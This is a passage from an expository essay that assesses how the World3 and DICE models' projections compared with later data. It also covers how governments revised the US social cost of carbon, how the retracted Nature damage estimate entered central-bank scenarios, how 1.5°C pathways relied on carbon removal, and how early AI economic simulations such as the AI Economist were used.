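Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the comparison to 2010 and found the same result. He drew attention to the dates in the standard run, where industrial output per person starts to fall steeply in about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population falls by half a billion a decade from about 2030. Turner asked whether the 2008 financial crisis might be an early sign of collapse, although his industrial data stopped in 2007. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2015) was sceptical. His blog post *Is global collapse imminent?*, which first appeared in 2014, called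 the date "a pretty big call", since 2015 was less than four months away.

### Four scenarios that barely differ

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used the 2004 version of World3, which the *Limits* team had recalibrated with two more decades of data. She added the scenario with doubled resources, which Turner had left out. For each of ten variables, she recorded which scenario came closest to the data, and if scenarios tied, she counted each of them. The high-technology scenario came closest seven times, doubled resources six times, the standard run four times and the stabilised world three times. For two variables, no scenario was close enough to count.

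Of the two leading scenarios, the one with doubled resources ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the high-technology one ends in only a moderate decline. Herrington acknowledges that the two barely diverge before 2020, so the data cannot show which is more accurate.

Her figures for the most recent year of data show how close all four scenarios were. A minus sign means the scenario was below the real figure.

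| | Standard run | Doubled resources | High technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Industrial output per person (three measures) | +1 to +7% | +3 to +9% | +3 to +9% | +12 to +19% |
| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |

The stabilised world scenario assumes that humanity adopts perfect birth control and deliberately limits industry from 2002. Neither happened, yet the scenario matches the observed data on food and welfare better than the standard run does. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a scenario's assumptions are true.

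In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington wrote that she could not name another model that had forecast as accurately as World3 several decades ahead. For population, at least, a straight line drawn from 1970 does as well. The world then had about 3.7 billion people and was adding about 75 million a year, which gives 7.45 billion for 2020. That is about 5 per cent too low, which matches the error of the best of the four World3 scenarios. World3 tracks many variables at once, but most of them also rose or fell smoothly.

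### Fitting the model afterwards

In 2023 Nebel, Kling and colleagues, in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, let a computer adjust 35 of World3's parameters to match the data of the past fifty years. They measured the error with the normalised root mean square deviation (NRMSD), which Turner and Herrington had also used:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

Suppose the data for three years are 100, 110 and 120, and the model gives 100, 115 and 132. The errors are 0, 5 and 12, and their squares average 56.3. The square root of that average is 7.5. Dividing 7.5 by the average of the data, 110, gives 0.068, or a typical error of about 7 per cent.

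Nebel and colleagues combined the scores for eight variables into a weighted total. This total fell from 0.3318 for the standard run to 0.2719 after recalibration, an improvement of 18 per cent. The fit improved most for industrial output and pollution. It worsened for food, resources and human welfare, and the error for welfare doubled.

The model and the data have no common scale for five of the variables, so the team compared yearly growth rates instead, which is a harder test. A forecast of zero growth every year would score at least 1. Food per person scored 1.06 in the standard run and 1.11 after recalibration, so World3 predicted its growth about as badly as a zero-growth forecast would.

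Some of the fitted values are also implausible. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 per cent. The delay before pollution takes effect grows from 20 years to 116, which makes pollution peak about half a century later. Two or three numbers, such as a starting level, a slope and a bend, can describe a smooth curve, so about two dozen could summarise all eight series. With 35 parameters to adjust, the fitting could therefore improve the score without making the model more realistic.

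The recalibrated run still ends in overshoot and collapse, beginning between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues took this as further support for the standard run. But they kept World3's fixed stock of resources, which makes that result likely for almost any parameters. They also fitted the model to all fifty years of data, which left none to test it on. A fairer test would be to fit the model to data up to 2000 and compare its projections with data from the years since.

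They are more cautious about what follows the peak. They write that the model's connections are "only valid for the rising edge", because people would reorganise their economies in a crisis. This caution is sensible, but it means they don't trust the model's account of the collapse.

### Since the predicted peaks

The steep fall in industrial output that the standard run shows from 2015 has not happened. Nebel and colleagues found that industrial growth had slowed, but they could not yet see a turning point. They also pointed to a drop in the United Nations' human development index and to the first rise in the world's death rate since 1964. Both changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic and have since reversed.

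The recalibrated model's own date was also wrong. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, an amateur's guest post on a blog sympathetic to *The Limits to Growth*, Warm (2026) reran the recalibrated model and found that it implied a severe industrial slump by 2025, which he acknowledges "did not occur". He blamed data distorted by the pandemic and raised the initial stock of resources by about a fifth, until the model's industrial output matched the world's production of motor vehicles. Vehicle production peaked in 2017 and again in 2025. The population grew by about 8 per cent between those years, so production per person has probably fallen, but vehicles are only a small part of industry. Warm concedes that three different values for the resource stock fit the vehicle data about equally well.

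Food production hasn't fallen either. Warm found no decline in cereals or meat up to 2023, and perhaps a slight one in fish after 2018. Population is still growing too, and would have to stop growing within roughly four years to match the standard run.

### Why the years of growth reveal so little

Turner made the best argument for taking the match seriously. In World3 every sector affects the others, so a serious flaw in one should produce errors in several outputs. Since the outputs stayed close to the data for thirty years, he concluded that the model had "a degree of validation", but wrote that full confirmation would require either a collapse or good evidence for the model's thresholds.

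But a flaw can spread only from a part of the model that is already having an effect. In World3, extracting resources takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until about half of the original stock is gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter of the stock is left, and this climb destroys industry in the standard run. Turner estimated that between 76 and 91 per cent of the world's fossil fuels remained in 2000, so the steep part of the curve had still had no effect, as in the years before 1970. Similarly, pollution in World3 has to reach 40 times its 1970 level to shorten lives by 10 per cent, and by 2000 it had only about tripled.

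A simple calculation shows how weak such evidence is. Suppose someone thinks that collapse and a soft landing are equally likely. They also think that the data up to 2020 had a 90 per cent chance of occurring if the world is heading for collapse, and an 85 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing the data should raise their probability of collapse from 50 to 51 per cent.

The choice of proxies, the measurable quantities that stand in for the model's abstract ones, adds to the problem. All three studies used carbon dioxide for pollution, although pollution in World3 acts more like a poison than a warming gas. Herrington also tried plastic. Pollution in the standard run was 20 per cent too low by one measure and 59 per cent too high by the other. For resources, Turner used fossil fuels and assumed that other minerals would not run short. His low estimate of the original stock leaves out most coal,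 while his high estimate is mostly coal. The range between them is wide enough to include all three of his scenarios.

The two quantities that could cause a collapse therefore have the worst data. Pasqualino (2015), another recalibration of World3, rightly avoided assessing overshoot because accurate data on physical limits do not exist.

### How far DICE's projections moved

In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, Nordhaus (2018) reran the 1992 version of his DICE model and compared its projections for 2015 with the actual figures.

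| For 2015 | 1992 version | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.9 billion | 7.4 billion |
| World output | $78 trillion | $105 trillion |
| Industrial carbon dioxide emissions | 42 billion tonnes | 36 billion tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 399 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Warming | 1.16°C | 0.85°C |

The figure for carbon dioxide in the air is less impressive than it looks, because nearly nine-tenths of that amount was already there in 1992. Most of the error in output came from a change in how economists convert currencies, so that error was not as bad as it looks.

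Projections for 2100 changed much more. Between 1992 and 2017, projected output rose from $218 trillion to $816 trillion, mainly because Nordhaus had originally expected productivity growth to slow sharply after 2025. Projected warming rose from 3.2 to 4.3°C. Nordhaus concluded that the economic projections were the least precise part of such models, while the environmental ones had been fairly stable.

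Nordhaus's estimate of the social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from about $5 to $31 per tonne. He introduced the revisions one at a time to see what each contributed. The new carbon cycle raised the estimate by 66 per cent, the new damage function by 59 per cent, and new settings for how people value the future and extra income by 47 per cent. These effects multiply, so together they raise the estimate nearly fourfold.

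Nordhaus was comparing two model estimates, and part of the change between them came from different value judgements. Nobody can observe the social cost of carbon, so the change was not strictly a forecasting error. It would still have mattered to a government that relied on the figure, because a regulation that cost $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided would have failed a test based on the first estimate and passed one based on the second.

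Nordhaus argues that revisions on this scale should not surprise anyone. He divided each change by the model's estimated standard deviation, and most results were below 1. The largest was about 1.2. But he acknowledges that the uncertainty estimates date from 2008 and later, when he already knew about many of the changes.

Since standard statistical tests don't work for these models, he also compared DICE with others and found its projections near the middle. Agreement between models is weak evidence when they can share a mistake. In the early 1990s both DICE and the IPCC greatly overestimated the future warming effect of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, because their projections didn't account for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased CFCs out. An error like this doesn't discredit a model, since governments may prevent a projected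 harm because someone warned them.

### The falling price of solar power

A more consequential error in process-based models was to underestimate how fast the cost of solar power would fall. In a 2022 paper, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent and none reached 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80 per cent, compared with the 23 per cent implied by the average projection.

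Because these models select technologies by price, an error in one price affects the whole energy mix. If the assumed price of solar power is too high, a model will use more nuclear power, fossil fuels with carbon capture, or later carbon removal instead, which can make them all seem more necessary than they are.

In *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue that modellers could not have foreseen the fall, because surprises are almost certain when many things are uncertain. With 15 independent quantities, there is an even chance that at least one will end up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. This explains why some technology would surprise the modellers, but not why nearly three thousand projections for the same technology all missed in the same direction, which looks more like a shared bias.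 Way and colleagues instead extrapolated past cost trends, using a method they had tested on the histories of more than 50 technologies.

### Should anyone judge models by their projections?

Elder and colleagues argue that people should use energy models to diagnose how a policy works rather than to predict the size of its effect. Suppose a model projects 20 to 50 per cent more wind power when the government covers some of the investors' risk. They consider that figure unreliable as a prediction. But the model can also show that lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. They consider this explanation useful because bankers and economists can test it without knowing anything about the model.

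A more surprising example comes from a model of American electricity, in which nuclear plants with heat storage reduced the need for batteries. The researchers traced this to the plants storing heat at midday, when solar power is cheap, and using it to generate extra electricity when demand is high. An engineer can check this reasoning even if every number in the model is wrong.

Elder and colleagues want modellers to try hard to disprove such explanations before publishing them, by checking whether the result comes from a bug, from their own input data or from the way they represented the system, and whether another explanation would account for it equally well.

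This is a good way to use a model, and it suits World3 better than predicting dates does. The idea that delays can carry an economy past its limits is useful even if industry doesn't peak when the model projects. But some uses require a number. To set a carbon price, a government needs more than an explanation of why carbon is harmful. Elder and colleagues accept that decision-makers often want simple recommendations quickly.

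The argument that World3 makes no predictions can also become an excuse for its misses. Its defenders have made this argument while treating each good match as evidence for the model, which is inconsistent unless they also count misses against it.

### What could count against a model

One fair test is to rerun an old model with the population, policies and prices that occurred. If its other outputs then match the data, the original error came from the scenario, and if they still miss, it came from the equations. Comparing the data with published scenarios does not separate these two sources of error, as Turner acknowledged about his own comparisons.

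For World3, the most useful thing to watch is the share of industrial capital that goes to resource extraction, because its rise causes the collapse in the standard run. If half of the world's resources are gone and that share is still small, the standard run is wrong about why industry declines. The model's defenders would have to say in advance how large they think the stock of resources is. Otherwise they can always postpone the date of the collapse by assuming a larger stock.

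DICE's damage function is much harder to check against observations. At 1.4°C of warming, the 2023 version implies a loss of about 0.7 per cent of world output. Economic growth often varies by more than that from year to year, so a loss half or twice as large would be difficult to detect. The differences between rival damage functions become obvious only at temperatures that climate policy is meant to prevent.

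## How governments and modellers used and adjusted the results

Governments seldom waited to see whether a model's projections came true. In July 1971, about a year after World2 was built, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Alan Cottrell, called Forrester's approach "the most important development of its kind since Keynes' General Theory". He soon invited Dennis Meadows to London. *Towards The Limits to Growth* (Seefried, 2011) quotes Cottrell's note from the British archives and traces how people in Britain and West Germany received the models. Most of them took up the general warning and ignored the numbers. Later, officials put the numbers from climate-economy models directly into regulations and central banks' scenarios, where a single assumption could determine the result.

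### A warning with many uses

*The Limits to Growth* reached the public through a well-organised campaign. According to Hecox, Potomac Associates, a new research organisation that held the publication rights, hired an editor and an illustrator to rework Donella Meadows's draft. It then hired a public relations firm to promote the book. Xerox paid for a launch at the Smithsonian that drew 250 guests. Newspapers focused on the prospect of collapse.

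Readers with very different politics found support in the book. The British magazine *The Ecologist*, apparently working from an advance copy, published a *Blueprint for Survival* in January 1972 that called for small self-sufficient communities and state control of population. In West Germany, the Christian Democrat Herbert Gruhl wanted a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, to limit births and consumption, while the Social Democrat Erhard Eppler used the book to argue for democratic socialism. World3 contains no parties, rights or forms of government, so none of these programmes can have come from the model.

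Effects on policy are harder to find. Edward Heath's government set up a Committee on World Future Trends in response to *World Dynamics* and the *Blueprint*. According to Seefried, the committee worried about population growth in poorer countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials, but never considered whether growth itself was the problem. In February 1972, Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, drew on the MIT work in a letter urging Europe to stop pursuing economic growth. He became the Commission's president the next month but left office within a year without turning the idea into policy.

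The West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, thought zero growth would be an insult to the poor, though he accepted that growth measured only by quantity did harm. His party put "quality of life" in the title of its 1972 election manifesto. But his government had created its environmental department in 1969–70, before the book appeared. During the 1974–75 recession, unemployment seemed more urgent than the environment, and some politicians began to treat environmental policy as a brake on growth.

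The public mostly remembered a prediction. Nearly fifty years later, Herrington had a similar experience, which she describes in the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today* (2022). Her comparison of World3 with recent data came out in November 2020. The following summer, headlines in many languages claimed it proved that society was on the brink of collapse, but the data could not yet distinguish the scenarios that end in collapse from those that don't.

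The newspapers simplified Herrington's work, but her own writing was also alarming. In the same article, she writes that World3's accuracy is a reason to take the model seriously and that humanity has a "now or never" chance to change direction. A reporter could reasonably read that as a conditional prediction, and headlines rarely include the conditions.

### Nine models and their clients

Donella Meadows later studied the use of models more systematically. In *The Electronic Oracle* (1985), she and Jennifer Robinson examined nine models of farming, population and industrial growth, none of them World3. They asked whether such models were as easy to inspect and test as their defenders claimed. Only four of the nine teams had published their equations. Some programs had grown so complicated that Meadows and Robinson doubted whether anyone on the modelling team understood them.

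The largest models needed the most testing but received the least, because each run took so much time and money. Two doctoral students had tested their models best. Modellers who tried out policies tended to test changes in only one direction, such as faster technical progress but not slower, or more fertiliser but not less. Meadows and Robinson also described a mistake closer to their own work, in which a misplaced decimal point in a model of about 200 equations produced wobbles in the graphs for several months. The modellers had a convincing explanation for the wobbles until an outside critic found the typing error.

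One case dates from the same months as *The Limits to Growth*. A commission on American population growth hired a team at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, to compare a future of two-child families with one of three-child families. Using a model that divided the economy into 185 sectors, the team projected that known world reserves of 10 out of 19 minerals would be too small to meet demand, and that economic growth would strain resources more than population growth would.

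The team played down the shortages because it expected higher prices to bring new supplies and substitutes, although nothing in the model linked prices to depletion. The commission then warned about population growth and left out the finding on economic growth. The team may well have been right about prices, since Nordhaus made much the same argument against Forrester. But the reassurance came from the modellers' beliefs, and readers of the final report would have thought it came from the computer. President Nixon disowned the commission because it had recommended more liberal abortion laws.

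Meadows and Robinson counted four of the nine models as having at least partly achieved their stated aims. Good documentation made little difference. The builders of CHAC, a model of Mexican farming, never documented it adequately, but they persuaded the World Bank that wells were a better investment than lining canals, using the bank's own assumptions and test of profitability.

A clear and thoroughly tested model of cattle herding in the Sahel implied that American aid had harmed the region. The aid agency that had commissioned the model dropped it and tried to suppress the findings. The same agency was delighted with TEMPO, whose case for slower population growth followed from the form of a single equation.

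The agency's choice suggests that a client may care less about a model's quality than about whether its conclusion is acceptable. But nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and Meadows and Robinson admitted that they favoured models whose conclusions called for great changes.

### The official American price of carbon

American agencies began to price carbon dioxide regularly after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule in 2008 that left out the benefit of lower emissions. The court wrote that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". Agencies then chose their own figures. In a single rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. In 2009 officials from several agencies agreed on temporary values, with a central figure of $19, the midpoint of estimates of $5 and $33.

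The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon published the first permanent values in its *Technical Support Document* (2010). The group ran DICE, FUND and PAGE with the same assumptions about population, growth and climate sensitivity, and weighted them equally. For a tonne emitted in 2010, it recommended $5, $21 and $35 at discount rates of 5, 3 and 2.5 per cent. It added a fourth value, $65, for the possibility of much worse damage than expected. The group offered these figures "with all due humility" and asked agencies to consider all four, although it called $21 the central value.

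A tonne emitted later does more damage, so a fair comparison has to use the same year of emission. The table gives the official central values for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Year of estimate | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $32 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2016 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017 | $7, or about $1 | 3%, or 7% | United States only |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
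| 2023 | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |

The 2017 values are in 2018 dollars and the others in 2020 dollars, which makes little difference.

The first increase came almost entirely from revised models. In 2013 the working group adopted newer versions of all three models but kept its own discount rates, growth scenarios and climate sensitivity. By 2016 this and some minor corrections had raised the central value by nearly 60 per cent. The increase reflected a change in evidence, in the sense that the modellers had updated their views of how warming causes harm, though much of their evidence was weak.

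In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow the government's general guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The agencies kept the same models but counted only damage within the United States, and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that at the 3 per cent rate the value fell from $50 to $7. Since the models and the rate were the same, the whole fall came from leaving out foreign damage. The 7 per cent rate reduced the value further, and the magazine Resources gave the new range as $1 to $7.

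This change came from a judgement that American regulators should count American losses, as they do for most regulations, and not from any new finding about the climate. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, which President Biden had revived, objected in its *Technical Support Document* (2021) that damage abroad also reaches Americans through trade, migration and conflict. It added that other countries are more likely to cut their emissions if the United States does.

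These are partly factual claims, and nobody knows how strongly other governments respond. But if every country counted only its own losses, each would ignore most of the harm it caused. The United States would ignore about six-sevenths of its share, by the GAO's figures.

The revived group brought back the 2016 values, adjusted only for inflation, so the return from $7 to $51 was another change in whose losses were counted. The group acknowledged that the values were probably too low, because the models left out many kinds of harm and newer research supported a lower discount rate.

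The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the value to $190 in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The agency replaced the three old models with newer climate equations, population and growth projections, and damage estimates, including those in GIVE. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a commentary on the draft, attributes the increase largely to improved science and a lower discount rate.

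Both sets of estimates include a value at 2.5 per cent, so the effect of the new science can be separated from that of the lower discount rate. At that rate, the old models gave $76 and the new ones $120, so the science raised the value by a little under 60 per cent. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent raised the old value from $51 to $76, and lowering it from 2.5 to 2 per cent raised the new one from $120 to $190. Together, the two reductions multiplied the value by about 2.4. This split is approximate because the EPA also changed how discounting responds to economic growth.

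The lower discount rate was partly a response to evidence that interest rates had fallen for decades. But basing the treatment of future generations on interest rates is a value judgement, and that judgement had not changed.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump issued an executive order that disbanded the working group again. The order described the calculation of the social cost of carbon as "marked by logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization". In May, Jeffrey Clark's (2025) *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* repeated those words as the administration's policy.

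*White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that Clark, then the White House's acting regulatory chief, told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it. He expected such cases to be "zero to none". Pindyck had made a similar complaint about the evidence but still favoured cutting emissions.

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its Endangerment Finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) identifies the finding as the legal basis, until then, for federal climate rules under the Clean Air Act. The repeal removed the grounds for many of the rules in which the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide had mattered, though it did not address that cost itself.

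All these changes were public, and anyone could trace each one to a particular assumption. When the GAO reviewed the working group's methods in 2014, it found that the group had relied on consensus and published research and had disclosed the limits of its estimates. Even so, each administration ended up with a value that suited its climate policy. Pindyck had warned that modellers could get the value they wanted by choosing a discount rate, and officials found they could also do it by choosing whose losses to count.

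### Which estimates reach print

Researchers can influence the published results that officials draw on by choosing which estimates to report. In a 2015 paper, *Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Tomas Havranek and colleagues collected 809 estimates from 101 studies. If researchers published everything they found, very uncertain estimates would fall above and below the average about equally often. The team found instead that estimates whose margin of error included zero were less likely to appear, which pushes the published average up. The evidence was stronger in journals than in unpublished papers.

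Correcting for the missing results puts the average somewhere between zero and $130 per tonne of carbon, or at most about $35 per tonne of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This range is too wide to serve as a new official value. Low estimates can also go missing for innocent reasons. For example, a modeller who finds that warming might be good for the world may suspect a mistake and check the program again. But if nobody checks as hard when the estimate is high, the published average will still be too high.

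Frances Moore and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion by asking experts about the literature. The experts believed published estimates were too low, because too few models included important kinds of damage and many used discount rates that were too high. The researchers trained a machine-learning program to predict estimates from the features of the models behind them, then weighted those features as the experts considered appropriate. The resulting estimates averaged $284 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a range from $32 to $874.

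Both findings could be true, because Havranek and colleagues looked for results that researchers had obtained but not published, while Moore and colleagues looked for models that researchers had seldom built. The literature may be missing both low estimates and many of the reasons for high ones. However, the $284 figure summarizes the opinions of experts, who formed them partly by reading the same literature.

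Tol (2021) found that published estimates of the social cost of carbon have risen even after allowing for inflation, the year of emission and the discount rate. Over ten years they rose from $33 to $146 per tonne of carbon at a high discount rate, and from $446 to $1,925 at a low one. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, the rise is from about $9 to $40 at the high rate and from about $122 to $525 at the low one. Tol attributes the rise to growing knowledge about climate change. That probably explains some of it, but a change in which results researchers choose to publish could also have raised the published estimates.

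Surveying experts is one way to choose a discount rate without relying on a single modeller. In the best-known survey, published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 economists who had published on discounting what rate governments should use for safe long-term projects. The median answer was 2 per cent, the figure Cai cites. More than three-quarters of the economists found that rate acceptable, even though most didn't follow the Ramsey rule in reaching their own figures. The median rate of pure time preference was 0.5 per cent.

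Martin Weitzman had asked 2,160 economists a similar question for a paper published in 2001, and their average answer was about 4 per cent. The two surveys don't show that economists came to give the future more weight, because the questions and respondents differed and interest rates fell in between. The answers depend heavily on when and how economists are asked. Wide acceptance of 2 per cent doesn't settle much either, because most of Drupp's experts would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent, and the social cost of carbon in DICE varies more than fivefold across that range.

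Weitzman also showed that averaging the experts' rates can mislead. Suppose half of them choose 1 per cent and half choose 4 per cent. A loss of $1 trillion in a century is worth $370 billion today at the lower rate and $20 billion at the higher one, for an average of $195 billion. A single rate of about 1.65 per cent gives that figure, well below the average rate of 2.5 per cent. American officials made a similar adjustment in 2009, which raised one of their temporary estimates from $33 to $55. The method makes sense if the experts are unsure about future interest rates, but not if they disagree about values.

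### A retracted estimate in central banks' scenarios

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, published *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* in *Nature*. They used records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. They concluded that the world was already committed to losing 19 per cent of its income by 2049 (likely range 11 to 29 per cent), compared with a world without further climate change. Cutting emissions could do little to change this loss, because different emission paths take decades to produce very different temperatures.

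The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted the study's damage function that November. Banks and supervisors use the network's scenarios to test whether loans and investments could withstand climate change or climate policy. The new function raised the projected loss from warming under current policies to about 15 per cent of world output by 2050, far above the previous edition's figure. The Potsdam Institute, which produced the study, also helps to produce the NGFS scenarios.

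In August 2025 *Nature* published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who found that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan. The country's regional data for 1995 to 1999 were wrong, and output appeared to collapse in a single year when the series changed. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 per cent.

Uzbekistan's regions made up less than 1 per cent of the total, but fitting such a model usually means minimising the squared errors, so if growth normally varies by about 3 percentage points, a false drop of 90 points counts as much as 900 ordinary variations. If that drop coincides with unusual weather, the fitted curve will bend towards it.

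In a separate critique, Christof Schötz argued that the study had understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so 1,600 regions don't provide 1,600 independent pieces of evidence.

The Potsdam team corrected the data, allowed for the links between neighbours and added controls for trends in the Uzbek figures. The central estimate for mid-century fell slightly, to about 17 per cent, but the range widened to between 6 and 31 per cent. The team accepted that the changes were too large for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The similarity of the two estimates carries less weight because the team chose the extra controls after learning what was wrong.

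The damage function had been in the NGFS scenarios for thirteen months when the network acknowledged the retraction. The network's projections of energy use and carbon prices come from process-based models and didn't depend on the faulty estimate. To estimate losses from warming, users could go back to an older damage function, which Wenz had also helped develop, or wait for a new one. A bank that had already tested its loans against the higher losses had to decide for itself whether to repeat the work.

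This record contains no evidence that the Potsdam team wanted a particular answer. Outsiders found the fault because the data were open, and the retraction shows that scientific criticism works, but more slowly than institutions adopt a striking result. The NGFS took up the estimate within seven months of its publication, while the published critique took sixteen months.

### How modellers kept 1.5°C within reach

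The pathways for limiting warming to 1.5°C are the clearest evidence that modellers adjusted their work to a client's needs. When the IPCC completed its fifth assessment in 2014, only a few studies had explored that goal. In December 2015 governments adopted it in the Paris Agreement, alongside the weaker aim of staying well below 2°C, and asked the IPCC for a special report. By the time the report appeared in 2018, modelling teams had supplied 90 pathways that ended the century at or below 1.5°C. Warming stayed below that level throughout in only nine of these, and in the rest it exceeded 1.5°C before coming back down.

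Emissions had kept rising, so the teams needed new assumptions to reach a harder goal in less time. Some assumed lower energy use or faster electrification. All the pathways that limited warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot also removed between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century. Many relied on growing crops, burning them in power stations, and capturing and burying the carbon dioxide.

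Carbon dioxide removal is useful to a modeller because it can make up for any delay in cutting emissions, as long as the modeller allows enough of it. Suppose the world can emit another 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and now emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall steadily to zero over 30 years, they total 600 billion tonnes. If they stay level for ten years before starting the same decline, they total 1,000 billion. After that delay, a model can meet the limit only by cutting emissions to zero in ten years instead of 30, or by removing 400 billion tonnes later.

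The assumption of carbon removal had already spread through the pathways for 2°C. The IPCC's 2007 assessment had only six scenarios in its most ambitious category, which allowed 2.0 to 2.4°C of warming. The 2014 assessment had 116 that were likely to stay below 2°C, and 101 of them relied on removal. Oliver Geden, a German policy analyst, warned in *Nature* in May 2015 that politicians were pressing climate advisers to keep the target looking attainable. He argued that as governments delayed, modellers added more removal in later decades, which let politicians keep claiming there was still time. He warned that advisers who went along with this risked their integrity.

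In *Navigating the Political* (2022), Lisette van Beek and colleagues used interviews and documents to study the process. One co-author, Detlef van Vuuren, leads the team behind IMAGE, a major process-based model. The researchers call the process "political calibration", meaning that modellers continually adjust their work to stay relevant to policymakers. Modellers discuss with officials which questions matter and which assumptions seem believable, and the answers influence what they model next. The term does not imply fraud. Manski describes a cruder practice, in which people choose assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion, and he considers it one source of what he calls "incredible certitude".

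Selecting results can have the same effect as adjusting them. A model that cannot meet a target produces no pathway, so its failure may not appear in a collection of results. In 2010 Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol pointed out that this makes strict targets look cheaper than they are, because the average cost includes only the models that succeeded. If three models put the cost at 2, 3 and 4 per cent of output and seven others cannot meet the target, reporting an average cost of 3 per cent is accurate but very misleading.

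Modellers can fairly reply that answering a client's question is their job. Governments asked what reaching 1.5°C would take, and the pathways were a conditional answer. If a pathway requires hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide removal, officials can take that as a warning. The 2018 report stated that removal at that scale was unproven and that relying on it was a major risk. If modellers had refused to study the goal because they thought it unrealistic, they would have been making a political judgement that belonged to their clients.

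The four example pathways in the 2018 report also gave governments a real choice between using much less energy and relying on a carbon removal industry that barely existed. One pathway did without burning crops for energy and capturing the carbon, because it assumed that the world would use about a third less energy in 2050 than in 2010. Another used that method to remove nearly 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 15 billion tonnes a year if spread over eighty years. In the early 2020s, all the newer removal methods combined, which exclude planting trees, removed little more than one million tonnes a year.

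The reply is weaker when modellers relax a limit only because the target would otherwise be out of reach. Updating a model to reflect a fall in solar prices also makes 1.5°C easier to reach, but modellers have reason to do that regardless of its effect on the target. Allowing more carbon removal because a decade has passed without emissions cuts is different, since the delay is no evidence that removal has become easier. Officials who ask only how to reach a goal are unlikely to learn that it may be impossible unless modellers also report the runs that failed and the assumptions they had to change.

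## AI systems that simulate economies and societies

The builders of World3 and DICE chose the curves and equations that describe how people behave. In newer simulations, software learns the behaviour. Some researchers use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, rewarding actions that turn out well. Others ask language models to play households or citizens. A neural network can also learn to imitate an existing model that is too slow to run thousands of times.

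### Workers and a tax planner that learn together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated world in which four or ten workers collect materials, trade them and build houses for money. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year a separate program, the planner, sets a tax rate for every income bracket. The workers share the revenue equally.

The workers start with no knowledge of this world. Training rewards them for income after tax and penalises them for work, while the planner's reward is the welfare of the whole group. Each new tax schedule changes the workers' best strategy, and their response changes which schedule is best, so training easily becomes unstable. The team therefore started training without taxes and introduced them gradually.

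Some of the workers became builders and others traders, though nobody told them to specialise. They also learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between years. For example, if the rate is 50 per cent on the first $50 a year and 10 per cent on anything above that, a worker who earns $50 in each of two years pays $50 in total. One who earns $100 in the first year and nothing in the second pays $30.

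Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with those given by economist Emmanuel Saez's formula. In a simple economy with a single time step, where Saez's formula is the best possible answer, the planner found the same taxes. In one version of the larger world, its taxes beat the formula by 8 per cent on a measure of average well-being and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16 per cent gain on the second measure.

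Multiplying equality by productivity involves a value judgement about how much output to give up for more equality. Suppose one economy produces 100 units with an equality score of 0.5, and another produces 70 units with a score of 0.75. The products are 50 and 52.5, so the planner prefers the second economy although it is 30 per cent poorer. The measure of well-being also involves a judgement, because it weights workers by the inverse of their pre-tax income, so someone who earns half as much counts twice as much. Negishi weights in climate models do roughly the opposite, giving more weight to those with higher incomes.

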